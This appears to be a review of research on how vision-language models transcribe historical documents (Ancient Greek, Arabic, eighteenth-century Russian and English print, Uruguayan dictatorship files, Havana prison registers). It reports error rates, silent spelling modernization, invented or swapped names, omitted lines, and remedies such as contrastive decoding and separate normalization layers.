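*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these explanations on scholarly texts. It compares five vision-language models with two traditional recognizers, Tesseract and Kraken, first on 90 scanned pages of Ancient Greek editions and about 3,200 lines of Arabic. On the Greek scans, the best traditional recognizer and the best vision-language model had similar median character error rates, 4.1% for Kraken and 5.1% for Qwen3-VL-8B. But the vision-language models' misreadings were more often real words. When these models got the letters of a Greek word wrong, the result was a real Greek word 27% of the time, against 17% for Kraken and 21% for Tesseract. In Arabic the figures were 45%, 22% and 34%.

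The team next printed new pages with altered text. In the harshest version they moved letters around within each sentence but kept the length of every word. They scored the output against the scrambled text, ignoring accents and spaces. These are the character error rates in Greek:

| System | Normal text | Scrambled letters |
|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 1% | 4% |
| Tesseract | 2% | 8% |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4% | 16% |
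| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5% | 26% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 2% | 39% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 14% | 82% |

A few pages of endless repetition can inflate such rates, so the team also calculated the median change. The median increase was 12.6 to 42.5 points for the vision-language models and 2.8 to 6.1 for the traditional recognizers. In Arabic, too, every vision-language model's output differed more from the printed text than either traditional recognizer's did. Arabic letters change shape depending on their neighbours, so scrambling them also alters how they look, but the extent of that alteration did not consistently predict the loss of accuracy.

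Kraken had an advantage because its developers had trained it on similar Greek editions. But Tesseract was trained mostly on artificial Greek pages and still stayed close to the scrambled text, so training on similar material probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Reordering the words while leaving each word intact had little effect on any system. In these tests, the prior therefore seems to act mainly on spelling within words.

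#### How much did the image contribute to the wrong words?

Scrambled text might also confuse a model without any pull towards real words. To check, Karamolegkou and colleagues went back to the errors on real scans and calculated the probability of each token twice, once with the image and once without it:

image gain = log P(token | image, prompt) − log P(token | prompt)

A gain near zero means that the model would have been about as likely to write the token without seeing the page. The team could measure this in three of the models. The table compares small slips, such as a wrong accent on the right letter, with errors that produced a different word:

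| Median image gain | olmOCR-2-7B | Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greek, small slips | 1.40 | 1.88 | 1.30 |
| Greek, different word | 0.17 | 2.04 | 1.97 |
| Arabic, small slips | 4.44 | 2.31 | 3.46 |
| Arabic, different word | 3.53 | 1.48 | 2.50 |

If these are natural logarithms, a gain of 0.17 means the image made olmOCR's wrong Greek words only about 1.2 times as likely, compared with about seven times for Qwen3-VL-8B. Karamolegkou and colleagues conclude that in Greek only olmOCR clearly shows the prior overriding the page, while the two general-purpose models still depend on the image when they are wrong. The models don't differ in this way in Arabic, where all three had a lower gain for different words than for small slips.

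However, a high image gain does not rule out an override. Suppose the page reads "broᵗ 3 Mooss". Without the image, a model gives "Moose" a probability of 1 in 1,000 after "broᵗ 3", because beaver and otter are just as plausible, and gives "Mooss" 1 in a million. The image rules out beaver and otter, and the probability of "Moose" rises to 98%. The image gain is about 6.9, higher than anything in the table, yet the model still prefers the wrong spelling because of its prior. The measure is good at finding words written with little evidence from the page, but much less useful for finding modernized spellings, because the image and the prior agree on nearly every letter.

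#### Can software weaken the prior?

If a strong prior is the problem, one remedy is to subtract part of it. The method M3ID does this at each token by lowering the scores of words that would be likely without the image. A similar method, visual contrastive decoding (VCD), compares the page with a deliberately blurred, noisy copy. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested both on the two Qwen models. The table shows the change in median character error rate, in percentage points, so negative numbers are improvements:

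| Method and model | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| M3ID, Qwen3-VL-2B | −1.06 | +7.76 |
| M3ID, Qwen3-VL-8B | −1.73 | +2.91 |
| VCD, Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.25 | −2.95 |
| VCD, Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.13 | −0.50 |

M3ID helped in Greek but did harm in Arabic, while VCD helped in Arabic and made no significant difference in Greek. The reason for this difference is unclear, but both methods also remove some correct predictions that the prior supplies. A cruder fix, which blocked every token containing letters from another script, raised the Greek error rate of all five models by 12 to 75 points. In Arabic, it barely affected four of them but raised the fifth model's error rate by 79 points. Having a model revise the finished text helped more often in Greek than in Arabic, where it worsened the results of six of the seven systems.

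Plain instructions had a more consistent effect. Lee and colleagues told two small models that the page might contain typos and that they should copy everything exactly. This removed roughly 30 to 50% of the extra errors caused by altered text, but one model's word error rate on normal pages rose from 0.29% to 0.66%. An archive would need to test any of these fixes on its own documents and model.

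### How strange does old language look to a model?

The prior can be measured directly on text, without images. Levchenko (2026), in *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?*, took 732 sentences from five Italian books printed between 1610 and 1689 and paired each with a modern version. GPT-5-mini wrote the modern versions, and a person checked that the meaning was the same. Levchenko then calculated how well a small language model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, could predict each one. The measure is perplexity:

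perplexity = exp(−average log P(token | preceding tokens))

A perplexity of 50 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens each time. On average, the seventeenth-century sentences had 2.42 times the perplexity of their modern versions. The ratio was 3.22 for an academic preface of 1687 but only 1.81 for a book of historical portraits printed two years later, so genre mattered more than date.

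Old spelling was not the main cause of the 1687 text's high perplexity. When Levchenko modernized only the long s, perplexity rose from 3.27 to 3.63 times that of the modern version. Levchenko suggests that a consistently old text signals its period to the model, while a half-modernized one looks like modern Italian full of odd words. Eighteenth-century Russian fits this account. Its obsolete letters split words into many more tokens, but its vocabulary and grammar are closer to modern Russian, and its perplexity was only 1.25 times that of the modern version. The ratio for the 1840–42 edition of Alessandro Manzoni's *I Promessi Sposi* was 1.70. The model has probably seen this famous novel in training, so a test on famous works would make old Italian look easier than it is.

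When Levchenko added a short line before each sentence identifying it as seventeenth-century Italian, perplexity fell by an average of 58%. For the Russian sentences, it fell by 17%. Levchenko does not report a test with an unrelated introduction, so part of the effect may come from putting any introduction before a short, isolated sentence.

A 58% fall makes each token about 2.4 times as probable on average. If "Mooss" gained by that factor and "Moose" stayed the same, the odds in favour of "Moose" in the worked example would drop from 50 to 1 to about 21 to 1, and the model would still write "Moose". A period prompt could help a rare spelling more than the average word, but this study can't show whether it does, because it used a text-only model and did not measure transcription. A model can also err in the other direction by inserting letters or forms older than the document's own, which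 is known as over-historicization.

### When the prior is right

Human readers of old handwriting rely on expectations too. They work out illegible letters from the words they can read and from what they know about the writer, such as which goods a merchant sold and how he wrote his prices. A model without a prior could not use this context to read unclear letters.

The best-known example comes from the 1758 daybook of a merchant in Albany, New York. In *Has Google Quietly Solved Two of AI’s Oldest Problems?* (2025), Humphries describes giving a page to an unreleased Google model, probably Gemini 3, and asking for an exact transcription. One line reads "To 1 loff Sugar 145 @ 1/4 0 19 1". It records a loaf of sugar at 1 shilling and 4 pence per unit, for a total of 19 shillings and 1 penny. The model transcribed "145" as "14 lb 5 oz".

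This looked like an invention until Humphries checked the sum. There were 12 pence in a shilling, so the price was 16 pence and the total 229 pence:

229 / 16 = 14.3125 lb = 14 lb 5 oz

At that price, 145 pounds of sugar would have cost over £9. The total at the end of the line therefore makes "14 lb 5 oz" far more likely than "145 lb", even though the digits alone allow either.

Humphries thinks this is a sign of spontaneous reasoning, though he admits that nobody outside Google knows what the model did. He could not repeat the result, despite hundreds of attempts to get the same test version again. A reader of the article suggested a simpler explanation based on spacing, because the gap between the 4 and the 5 looks slightly wider than the gap between the 1 and the 4. A model with sharp enough vision could have read "14 5" from the page and needed to work out only the units. Good transcription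 also probably doesn't generally depend on long calculation, since Gemini 3 Pro read best with its reasoning set to the minimum.

However the model reached its answer, the answer was probably correct, but it was not a faithful transcription because "lb" and "oz" are not on the page. An editor would print "145" and put the weight in a note, so that readers could see both the clerk's figures and the interpretation. The same model also changed "2/", the clerk's way of writing 2 shillings, to "2/0". Humphries finds this clearer but counts it as strictly an error, and the change might matter to a historian of accounting.

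Historical knowledge can also help with names. FromThePage's *AI With Historical Instincts?* (2026) describes a live demonstration on a page from an archive at Queen's University in Canada. The demonstrator, who regularly works with such documents, could barely read the French names on it. Gemini's reasoning mentioned "Gervais", "Toussaint Laplante", "Fish Creek" and "Batoche", and it concluded that the page was about the North-West Rebellion of 1885 without being told what the collection was. Once a model has identified the event, names and places connected with it become more probable, which may make an ambiguous scrawl readable.

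FromThePage was pleased with the transcription but did not report checking it against a verified text. The same knowledge could lead a model to write a famous rebel's name when the page names an unknown man with a similar surname. The context that made the other names readable would also make this mistake look convincing.

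## How do models change spelling without saying so?

When a model changes the spelling of a document, nothing in the output marks the change. Usually the model modernizes the spelling, for example by changing "Mooss" to "Moose". *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it's a Bitter Lesson* reports that Gemini 3 Pro's errors on the English test pages were largely corrections of the writers' punctuation, capitals and spelling. On eighteenth-century Russian books, however, several models over-historicized the spelling by inserting letters that printers had abandoned decades earlier.

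### Russian books from between two reforms

Two government reforms of Russian spelling make it possible to tell whether a model transcribing an 18th-century book has modernised its spelling or made it more archaic. In 1708–1710 Peter the Great introduced Civil type, a simplified typeface for secular books that cut the alphabet from about 45 letters to 38. In 1918 the Bolsheviks abolished four more letters, including ѣ and і, and dropped the hard sign (ъ) that printers had put after every hard consonant at the end of a word. A book from 1780 should therefore contain letters that modern Russian lacks, but not the medieval ones that Civil type had dropped.

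Levchenko (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs for Historical Document OCR*, used 1,029 pages from 428 of these books, printed between 1752 and 1801. The scans came from a limited-access collection at the National Library of Russia. Nobody had published transcriptions of these pages, and Levchenko kept the new ones offline so that no model could have trained on them. An expert corrected all 28,657 lines by hand. A second reader checked 500 of them and agreed on 99.93% of the characters.

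Levchenko tested 12 models, the newest from spring 2025, and gives full results for 11. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest character error rate (CER), at 3.36%. Three traditional recognizers not trained on these books had CERs between 21.55% and 45.96% on a 100-page sample. A version of TrOCR trained on about 500 of the pages reached 1.83% on pages it had not trained on, so a specialized tool was still more accurate when it had training data from these books.

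CER gives a lost ѣ the same weight as a lost comma, so Levchenko added two measures. The *Historical Character Preservation Rate* covers the letters that belong to the period (і, ї, ѣ and ъ):

preservation rate = period letters copied correctly / period letters in the ground truth

The results appear as the corresponding error rate, so 9.83% means that a model got about one period letter in ten wrong. The *Archaic Insertion Rate* covers letters in the output that were already obsolete in Civil type. Levchenko reports it as the share of files with such letters and, in a companion paper on the same books, as an average per document. That paper is Levchenko, *Building Historical Corpora with Multimodal LLMs*, from November 2025. These are some of the scores for whole pages:

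| Model | CER | Period-letter error | Obsolete letters per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.36% | 9.83% | 0.02 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.94% | 12.86% | 1.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL | 5.81% | 16.40% | 0.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.14% | 32.00% | not given |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.32% | 15.29% | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.90% | 16.94% | 0.32 |
| GPT-4o | 9.23% | 20.70% | not given |

CER predicts the other two columns poorly. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen have nearly the same CER, but Gemini 2.0 Flash gets twice as many period letters wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash has the second-best CER but also the most obsolete letters.

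#### Towards modern spelling

The period-letter score is an average, so it doesn't show how poorly models preserve the worst-affected letter. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 93.1% of hard signs and 91.7% of ѣ, which are common letters. No model kept more than 30.3% of the rarer ї, an *i* with two dots, and two kept only 2.1%. This letter appears about eight times per document in the books of the 1750s to 1770s, and the one-dotted і gradually replaces it by the end of the century. In 60 to 84% of cases, the models wrote the later і instead.

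A historian who relied on such a transcription would conclude that printers in 1755 already followed the usage of the 1790s. Levchenko adds that scholars had not documented this slow change, and a corpus transcribed by any of these models would not have shown it.

Some of the changes from ї to і may be ordinary misreadings. Levchenko argues that the models recognize ї and correct it, because they substitute a letter instead of leaving a gap. But a model that missed one of the two dots would also write і. Knowing how often і became ї would help separate the two explanations, since misreading should produce some errors in that direction and modernization should not. Other errors in the study clearly come from misread letter shapes. In this typeface т can look like ш, and Claude Sonnet 4 turned *соединиться* ("to unite") into *соединишься* ("you will unite"), which is neither older nor more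 modern.

#### Towards falsely old spelling

GPT-4o inserted obsolete letters in 59% of files. These included ѧ (little yus) and ѡ (omega), both standard in medieval manuscripts. In one line it replaced the я of *десяти* ("ten") with an obsolete letter but kept the я in the next word, *мѣсяцахъ* ("months"). GPT-4.1 made one part of a word more modern and another part more archaic. The book has *Ишпанїю*, an old form of "Spain", and the model changed ш to с, as in modern Russian, but ended the word with an obsolete letter.

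Faded ink and stains could explain some of the stray accents that models added. They probably don't explain the added letters, because Levchenko found those where medieval spelling would have had them, such as ѧ in the endings of reflexive verbs and ѡ in prepositions.

The likely cause, according to Levchenko, is that models learn "old Russian" as a single variety rather than distinguishing its periods. Modern editions and the Russian National Corpus mostly print eighteenth-century texts in post-1918 spelling, so the training data contains few authentic examples. The older spelling it does contain mixes Church Slavonic with later print, usually without dates. When the prompt or typeface indicates an old text, letters from several centuries become more probable together. This explanation fits the pattern of errors, but nobody outside the companies that train the models can check it against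 the training data.

All of these models are now out of date, and their successors may behave better. When Lee and colleagues shuffled letters in modern English words, 1.65% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors on those words restored the normal spelling, and none of Gemini 3 Flash's did, but 24% of GPT-5.4-mini's still did. Size alone made little difference among Qwen3.5 models, since shuffled words added about 1.5 points to the word error rate (WER) at 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Shuffling letters in modern words is also a much cruder test than transcribing the letter ї.

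### Do prompts, page size or a second pass help?

The obvious remedy is to ask for the original spelling, as every prompt in the Russian study did. *CHURRO* used a stricter prompt, which told models not to modernize or standardize the text and named the long s as a character to keep. The team added the long s example after noticing that most models were converting the text to modern English letters.

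Levchenko compared a short English prompt with two longer ones, one in English and one in Russian, that gave the book's title and date. The Russian prompt lowered the CER of several models by up to 2 percentage points, while the longer English prompt sometimes raised it. Neither longer prompt made much difference to GPT-4.1 or o4-mini.

The two long prompts differed in content as well as language, so this apparent effect of language may be due to content. The Russian prompt named both spelling reforms and listed Church Slavonic letters that Civil type does not have, while the English prompt only listed letters to preserve. A fair test would compare one prompt with its word-for-word translation.

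The Russian prompt also clearly improved the preservation of period letters. Obsolete letters fell from 0.23 to 0.13 per document, but this difference could be chance (p = 0.20), even though the prompt had told the models that these letters were absent. The wording may have undermined that instruction, because all the prompts asked for "Old Russian" spelling, and "Old Russian" is also the usual name for the medieval language.

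The amount of text in each image mattered more than the prompt. Levchenko gave the models whole pages, single lines, and a moving window of three lines from which they were to copy the middle one:

| Model | Page CER | Line CER | Window CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.36% | 9.35% | 7.83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.94% | 18.79% | 25.63% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.32% | 5.63% | 7.35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.90% | 7.55% | 9.59% |
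| GPT-4o | 9.23% | 23.75% | 11.93% |

Seven of the 11 models had their lowest CER with whole pages, four with single lines and none with the window. So more context usually helps a model read, but it also gives the language prior more text to predict from. The period-letter scores cover only whole pages, so they can't show whether transcribing line by line would preserve old spelling.

Levchenko tested post-correction, in which a model revises an existing transcription. Without the page image, models consistently made the transcription worse. With the image, the result was no better than what the same model produced from the image alone, and she suspects that the model simply transcribed the page again.

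Other studies have had better results. For instance, Gemini's text-only revision made transcriptions of the medieval English court records more accurate. That team wanted Latin with every abbreviation expanded, so the model's tendency to regularise forms often counted as an improvement. The same tendency counted as damage in Levchenko's study, which aimed to keep every old letter in the spelling.

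The quality of the first transcription matters too. In *When Do VLMs Help Arabic Manuscript OCR?* (2026), models received an image and Tesseract's transcription of it. This improved results on aged print, where Tesseract's output was noisy but partly readable, and harmed them on Maghribi (North African) script, where the output was too misleading. Shuffling Tesseract's text or removing the image made the results worse, so the models were using both.

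### Two ways of misreading English print

One might expect specialized training to stop models from changing spelling. Vesalainen and colleagues trained two systems, TrOCR and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on about 195,000 line images paired with transcriptions that kept the old spelling. They tested both on about 10,000 lines of English print from other books, dating from the early eighteenth century onwards.

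| | Qwen | TrOCR |
|---|---|---|
| CER, all lines | 0.60% | 1.05% |
| CER, colour scans | 0.50% | 0.82% |
| CER, black-and-white scans | 0.77% | 1.46% |
| WER, all lines | 2.48% | 3.89% |

Both error rates are low, and Qwen's is clearly lower. The two systems also normalized at similar overall rates once the team excluded the long s, but they changed different things. TrOCR mostly split joined letters, writing "Caesar" for "Cæsar". Qwen did that too, but it also changed "Antient history" to "Ancient history" and "imploy their thoughts" to "employ their thoughts". It did this even after training on a very large number of lines with unmodernized spelling, so fine-tuning evidently weakens the tendency to modernize without removing it.

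A proofreader has no reason to question "employ", but would notice TrOCR's typical failure, in which the model loses its place and errors spread along the line. For example, it transcribed "lords of, see Lords" as "jects of, see hards".

Qwen makes about 25 errors per 1,000 words and TrOCR about 39. Vesalainen and colleagues think Qwen's lower error rate may outweigh the risk of normalization even in demanding editions, provided editors know about the risk and watch for it. That seems right for an edition whose editors compare every line with the image. It is much less convincing for a corpus of a million pages that nobody will proofread, particularly if linguists will use it to study spelling.

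### Why uneven changes do more harm than a rule

When a model modernizes only some words, the old spellings that remain make the transcription look like evidence of how the original was spelled. An editor who prints every long s as *s* also loses information, but readers know exactly what was lost. A model's changes can be quite arbitrary. Gardella and colleagues found that one model corrected "avejas" but kept "permamentes", although the prompt had asked it to preserve spelling.

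Silent modernization can mislead anyone comparing how printers spelled. Suppose printer A used "imploy" in 80 of every 100 cases and printer B in 40. A's books survive on poor microfilm, where a model modernizes three quarters of the old spellings. B's books have good colour scans, where the model modernizes one quarter. The transcripts would show "imploy" in 20 of every 100 cases for A and 30 for B, so B would wrongly appear to have used it more often.

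| | Printer A | Printer B |
|---|---|---|
| "Imploy" in the books, per 100 cases | 80 | 40 |
| After a rule that modernizes every case | 0 | 0 |
| After uneven modernization | 20 | 30 |

The rule leaves no spelling differences to compare, so a researcher would have to go back to the images. With the uneven model, B wrongly appears to be the more old-fashioned printer because of a difference in scan quality.

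Changing models halfway through a project could have the same effect, since models alter spelling in different ways. The Claude models kept 68 to 73% of hard signs in the Russian books, against 93.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They also capitalized the hard sign in 16.5 to 18.4% of cases, apparently because printers often set the letter slightly above the line. Levchenko reports that the kinds of error also varied with a book's subject. If a model applied older spelling to some genres, a historian might wrongly conclude that the printers of those genres were conservative.

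Normalizing spelling directly harms dialect research, which relies on local spellings as evidence. Consistent normalization can help identify a medieval text's author, however. Researchers often do this by measuring how frequently certain words occur, and the text usually survives in copies by scribes who each spelled in their own way. Merging the spellings removes those differences, but researchers trying to identify the scribe need them. Uneven normalization helps with neither task, because it leaves one word in several forms and hides which of them the scribe wrote.

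Partial normalization also undermines search, although spelling is often normalized to improve it. If half the cases of "imploy" have become "employ", a search for either spelling finds only some of them. In 19.5% of cases, GPT-4.1 replaced the Cyrillic ї with a Latin *i*. Readers can't distinguish this letter from the Cyrillic і on screen, but search engines treat the two as different characters.

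### Normalizing openly

Many readers would still prefer the modern version. A family historian wants to know what a letter says, and most people find "¿Cómo estáis, Rocinante?" easier than the "estays, Rozinante" of the early editions of *Don Quixote*. Historians often prefer modern text too. *When Models Disagree...Transcription Accuracy Improves Significantly* explains that the looser score in the English tests ignores capitals and punctuation because such errors rarely change the meaning. Modernized text also suits programs that label grammar or find names, since most were trained on modernized editions and do badly on raw medieval text.

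These are good reasons to normalize text, but a model doesn't have to do it silently while reading the page. Clérice and colleagues want a separate step, called *pre-editorial normalization*. The first layer is a transcription that merges variant shapes of a letter but keeps the manuscript's spelling and abbreviations. A second program then works only from that text, expanding abbreviations, separating *u* from *v*, regularizing capitals and repairing obvious recognition errors. It should leave alone numerals and genuine spelling variants, such as a medieval *f* where classical Latin has *ph*. Readers get both layers and can compare them.

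The team trained such a program on 4.66 million pairs of passages in Latin and Old French, each matching an automatic transcription of a medieval manuscript with a published edition of the same work. On passages corrected by a philologist, the model had a character error rate of 6.7%, compared with 139.9% for Llama 3, a general language model given only instructions. About one word in five (20.7%) in the trained model's output still differed from the philologist's version.

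The model also changed spellings in ways its task did not allow. It tended to write classical *ph* instead of medieval *f*, and in Old French it replaced local spellings with the most common ones. Much of this comes from the training data. Where the Old French manuscripts had no abbreviation to expand, about half the words still differed from the edition, partly because editors had regularized them and partly because of recognition errors. The model learned the editors' regularized spellings along with their expansions, much as models seem to have learned from Russian editions to drop ѣ. In this case, though, a reader can see the change by looking at the first layer.

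Older methods may be good enough for this second step. *Two Spelling Normalization Approaches Based on Large Language Models* compared two small language models with a statistical translation system that works letter by letter. On Cervantes's plays, the statistical system left 1.3% of characters wrong, and the language models left 4.8% and 5.8%. On *Don Quixote*, the differences were not significant. But all the systems made mistakes that matter. In one line, three of them changed "Salid fuera" ("Come out"), which should have stayed as it was, to "Salí fuera" ("I went out").

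The arrangement also depends on a first layer that keeps the original spelling, but a vision-language model may already have modernized some of that spelling. An archive can measure this before committing to the arrangement. Levchenko estimates that adapting her two measures to another printed collection takes a list of its period letters and a pilot of 10 to 20 pages.

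## When do models invent, swap or leave out text?

Models can change a word's spelling, such as "imploy" to "employ", but they can also change what a document says by adding a name to a list, replacing one country with another, or skipping the line that records a prisoner's death. Mark Humphries and Lianne Leddy found no invented text when they tested models on English pages, but researchers in Uruguay found several kinds in tests on files from the country's military dictatorship. A historian who uses a language model to read Cuban prison registers reports that most of its errors are omissions.

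### A dictatorship's files on microfilm

The Berrutti Archive holds more than 3 million microfilmed pages, most of them produced by Uruguayan government agencies during the 1973–1985 dictatorship. Historians and human rights investigators use such archives to reconstruct state violence and identify its victims. Most of the pages are typewritten reports, often with handwritten notes. Every pixel in the scans is either black or white, and the scans contain heavy noise and overlapping marks.

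Gardella and colleagues tested 17 programs on 175 of these pages. They ran one of them, Qwen 3.6, both with and without reasoning, which gives 18 sets of results. These are eight of them:

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER | Mean WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6, with reasoning | General vision-language | 1.72% | 11.17% | 5.01% | 15.12% |
| Qwen 3.6, without reasoning | General vision-language | 2.01% | 9.19% | 5.54% | 18.58% |
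| Gemma 4 | General vision-language | 3.27% | 10.06% | 9.40% | 24.29% |
| Surya-OCR | Vision-language, made for OCR | 4.00% | 8.87% | 11.38% | 19.13% |
| Qianfan-OCR | Vision-language, made for OCR | 4.45% | 23.75% | 12.77% | 37.69% |
| DocTR | Traditional | 5.74% | 10.23% | 25.15% | 31.43% |
| Tesseract | Traditional | 11.86% | 20.92% | 29.63% | 41.21% |
| EasyOCR | Traditional | 20.70% | 25.41% | 62.28% | 59.47% |

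With reasoning, Qwen 3.6 had a median character error rate (CER) of 1.72% but a mean of 11.17%. Half of the pages had a CER of 1.72% or less, so the other half must have averaged about 21% or more. We can't tell from these two figures whether the model transcribed many pages poorly or a few extremely badly. A page that the model skips entirely has a CER of 100% and adds 0.6 percentage points to the mean. A page on which it repeats text until the CER reaches 1,000% adds 5.7 points.

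Most of the gap between Qwen's mean and median error rates probably comes from whole passages that the model skipped, added or garbled. The mean is 9.5 points above the median for CER and 10.1 points above it for word error rate (WER). Scattered misreadings would raise the WER much more than the CER, because a single wrong letter makes a whole word wrong. A skipped paragraph raises both by about the same amount.

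Gardella and colleagues conclude that vision-language models substantially outperform traditional recognizers. Most of the median character error rates support this, but the traditional recognizer DocTR has a lower mean error rate than nine of the 14 vision-language entries, including Qwen with reasoning. An archive that mainly needs accurate transcriptions of typical pages would choose Qwen, but the choice is harder if it must avoid losing a page without noticing.

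#### Missing passages and endless repetition

Some models left out text from the top, middle or bottom of a page. Others began correctly and then repeated the same few tokens, often where the page had a long row of dots or other repeated punctuation. A likely reason is that each dot the model writes makes another dot more probable, and the model can't reliably track how many it has copied.

Karamolegkou and colleagues found the same kind of loop in 1.1% of olmOCR's Ancient Greek pages and in 0.1 to 1.5% of the vision-language models' Arabic output. Neither Kraken nor Tesseract produced any. At a rate of 1.1%, an archive of 3 million pages would contain more than 30,000 loops. Anyone who opens the file will notice a loop, but they may miss a skipped paragraph because the remaining text can still read well.

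#### Corrected spelling

The models also corrected typing errors, though not consistently. Surya-OCR did this less than the other vision-language models, but when letters were unclear it often produced an English word instead of a Spanish one. Gardella and colleagues suggest that it is more biased towards English, which might also explain why it corrected fewer Spanish errors. DocTR made no apparent spelling corrections, but it sometimes misread letters.

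#### Added words and names

Gardella and colleagues report that models invented text even when the prompt included "Do not invent missing text" and an instruction to write "[ilegible]" where they could not read the page. Programs with their own fixed prompt did not receive these instructions.

Part of one page was too damaged for any text to be recovered. Most of the vision-language models shown in the comparison still wrote plausible words there, and different models wrote different words. If some trace of the original had survived, their readings should have had more in common, so the words almost certainly came from the models' language priors. The small model behind *CHURRO* made a similar guess when it wrote "Dit is een brief" ("This is a letter") for an unreadable Dutch letter.

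Models also added names to clearly printed lists, so poor legibility can't explain these additions. They might occur because an eleventh surname is always plausible after ten, and grammar doesn't mark where the list should end. In a list of people under arrest, an added name falsely records someone as a prisoner.

#### Swapped people and countries

Models also replaced the names of people and countries with those of other people and countries. The print was legible in most of the examples, and the new sentence was as fluent as the old one. Such errors barely affect the scores. On a page of 2,000 characters, changing "Paraguay" to "Uruguay" takes three edits and gives a CER of 0.15%.

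Gardella and colleagues think the models rely on learned expectations about which names are likely. Lee and colleagues found another possible source of error, which they call context leakage. When they tested Qwen3-VL-4B on single highlighted words, 3.9% of its answers for shuffled words were unrelated to the word, and most of these were other prominent words from the same page. The model also gave unrelated answers for 2.8% of unaltered words, so odd spelling was not the main cause.

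Reading one highlighted word is a different task from transcribing a page, but the same error could occur in both. If so, when a model swaps a name in a Uruguayan report, the wrong name might belong to someone mentioned a few lines away. This would be particularly harmful in a police file, because it could attribute one person's actions to someone else who appears in the case. Researchers could test this by checking how often the wrong name occurs elsewhere on the page.

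The study gives examples of these failures but doesn't count them, so it can't show how often errors such as swapped names occur.

Zhang and colleagues counted misleading errors in a very small sample, four lines of a medieval English court record. Their own recognizer made ten errors, but nine were either easy to understand or so garbled that a reader would go back to the manuscript. The other was a wrong word that made sense. Gemini then revised the text without seeing the image. The revised text had only four errors, but three of them were misleading ones that a reader would probably miss. Gemini had dropped the word *totius* ("of the whole") and changed *ea* to *eam*, although the manuscript is especially clear there and the recognizer had read it correctly.

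### Omissions in the Havana prison registers

*The Machine's Silences* (Sanjurjo, 2026) describes a year spent reading the registers of the royal prison of colonial Havana with a language model. The twelve volumes contain tens of thousands of pages and list thousands of prisoners, free and enslaved, with each person's name, age, legal condition, alleged offence, arresting authority and fate. The British Library's description of the digitisation project, the Endangered Archives Programme's *Havana's Royal Prison Logbooks (1836-98)*, mentions brittle, acidic paper and corroding ink.

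Sanjurjo finds that the model reads the notaries' handwriting quickly and mostly accurately. When it fails, it typically leaves something out, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the brief line recording a prisoner's death. He argues that omissions are harder to notice than invented details, because anyone who checks will see an invention but has to look specifically for missing text.

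Which errors people find depends on the direction in which they check. Someone who starts from the transcription and looks for each statement on the original page will discover an invented name, because nothing on the page matches it. But they could check every word this way and never notice that the model left out a line. To find the missing line, they would have to start from the page and look for each line in the transcription.

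Missing lines can distort a count even if every transcribed line is correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 prisoners died in custody and the model drops ten of the lines recording those deaths. A historian would calculate a death rate of 4% instead of 5%. The CER would barely reflect the loss, since omitting a 30-character note from a 2,000-character page produces a rate of only 1.5%, slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro's average on the English test pages.

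Sanjurjo does not name the model or say how many omissions the team found, so his account is an experienced reader's judgement rather than a measurement. He also writes that the model tends to guess confidently where it should leave a blank, so it evidently invents text in the registers too.

#### Why omissions are hard to measure

Standard tests can miss omissions when the ground truth leaves out the same text. El Jamiy and colleagues told their annotators to transcribe only titles and main text from the Arabic manuscripts, excluding independent marginal notes, tables and diagrams. This is a sensible way to test reading without testing layout, but the scores don't measure whether a model skips marginal notes.

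Sometimes the ground truth is incomplete by mistake. In a sample of 50 pages, the *CHURRO* team found two whose ground truth was missing part of the page. For one of them, it began halfway down the left column. A model that transcribed that whole page would appear to have invented half a column, and would score lower than a model that skipped the same lines.

Counting missing and extra items separately is more informative than a single error rate. Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The American Medical Directory Panel*, which checks transcriptions of a printed register of American physicians against a manually typed, double-entered copy. For the 1921 edition, a workflow built on Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered 94.13% of the roughly 150,000 entries in the typed copy, and 94.11% of the records it produced matched an entry in that copy.

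About 6% of the physicians were therefore missing, and about 6% of the output matched no physician. A badly misread name can count in both figures, as a missing physician and as an extra one. Neither figure includes entries that both the typists and the software overlooked.

### Why do the findings differ?

The three projects differ in almost every way that might matter. Zhang and colleagues' test on Latin court records is a useful fourth case because it used Gemini 3 Pro, which Humphries and Leddy also tested on English papers.

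| | Uruguayan files | English papers | Havana registers | Latin court records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | Typed, on noisy microfilm | 18th–19th-century hands | 19th-century notaries' hands | Medieval hands, heavily abbreviated |
| Language | Spanish | English | Spanish | Latin |
| Layout | Reports and lists | Letters, journals, minutes, legal papers | Registers with marginal notes | Blocks of text with words added between lines |
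| Model | 17 local programs | Gemini 3 Pro | Not named | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Instruction for unclear text | Mark it, do not invent | None | Not given | Make a best guess |
| Check | Ground truth and close reading | Ground truth | Repeated readings by the team | Ground truth |
| Main failures | Additions, swaps, omissions, corrected spelling | Corrected spelling, punctuation and capitals | Omissions | Invented lines |

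The disagreement is partly about definitions. *Gemini 3 Solves Handwriting Recognition and it’s a Bitter Lesson* does not count wrong names and numbers, or "these" for "those", as hallucinations. Gardella and colleagues might have classed some of these errors as semantic substitutions. But a different definition would not explain entire invented passages in the English transcriptions, so the difference in results is at least partly real.

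The English sample is also small for detecting rare failures. If a model invented a passage on one page in every 50, a test of 50 pages would have a 36% chance of containing no such page:

(1 − 1/50)^50 ≈ 0.36

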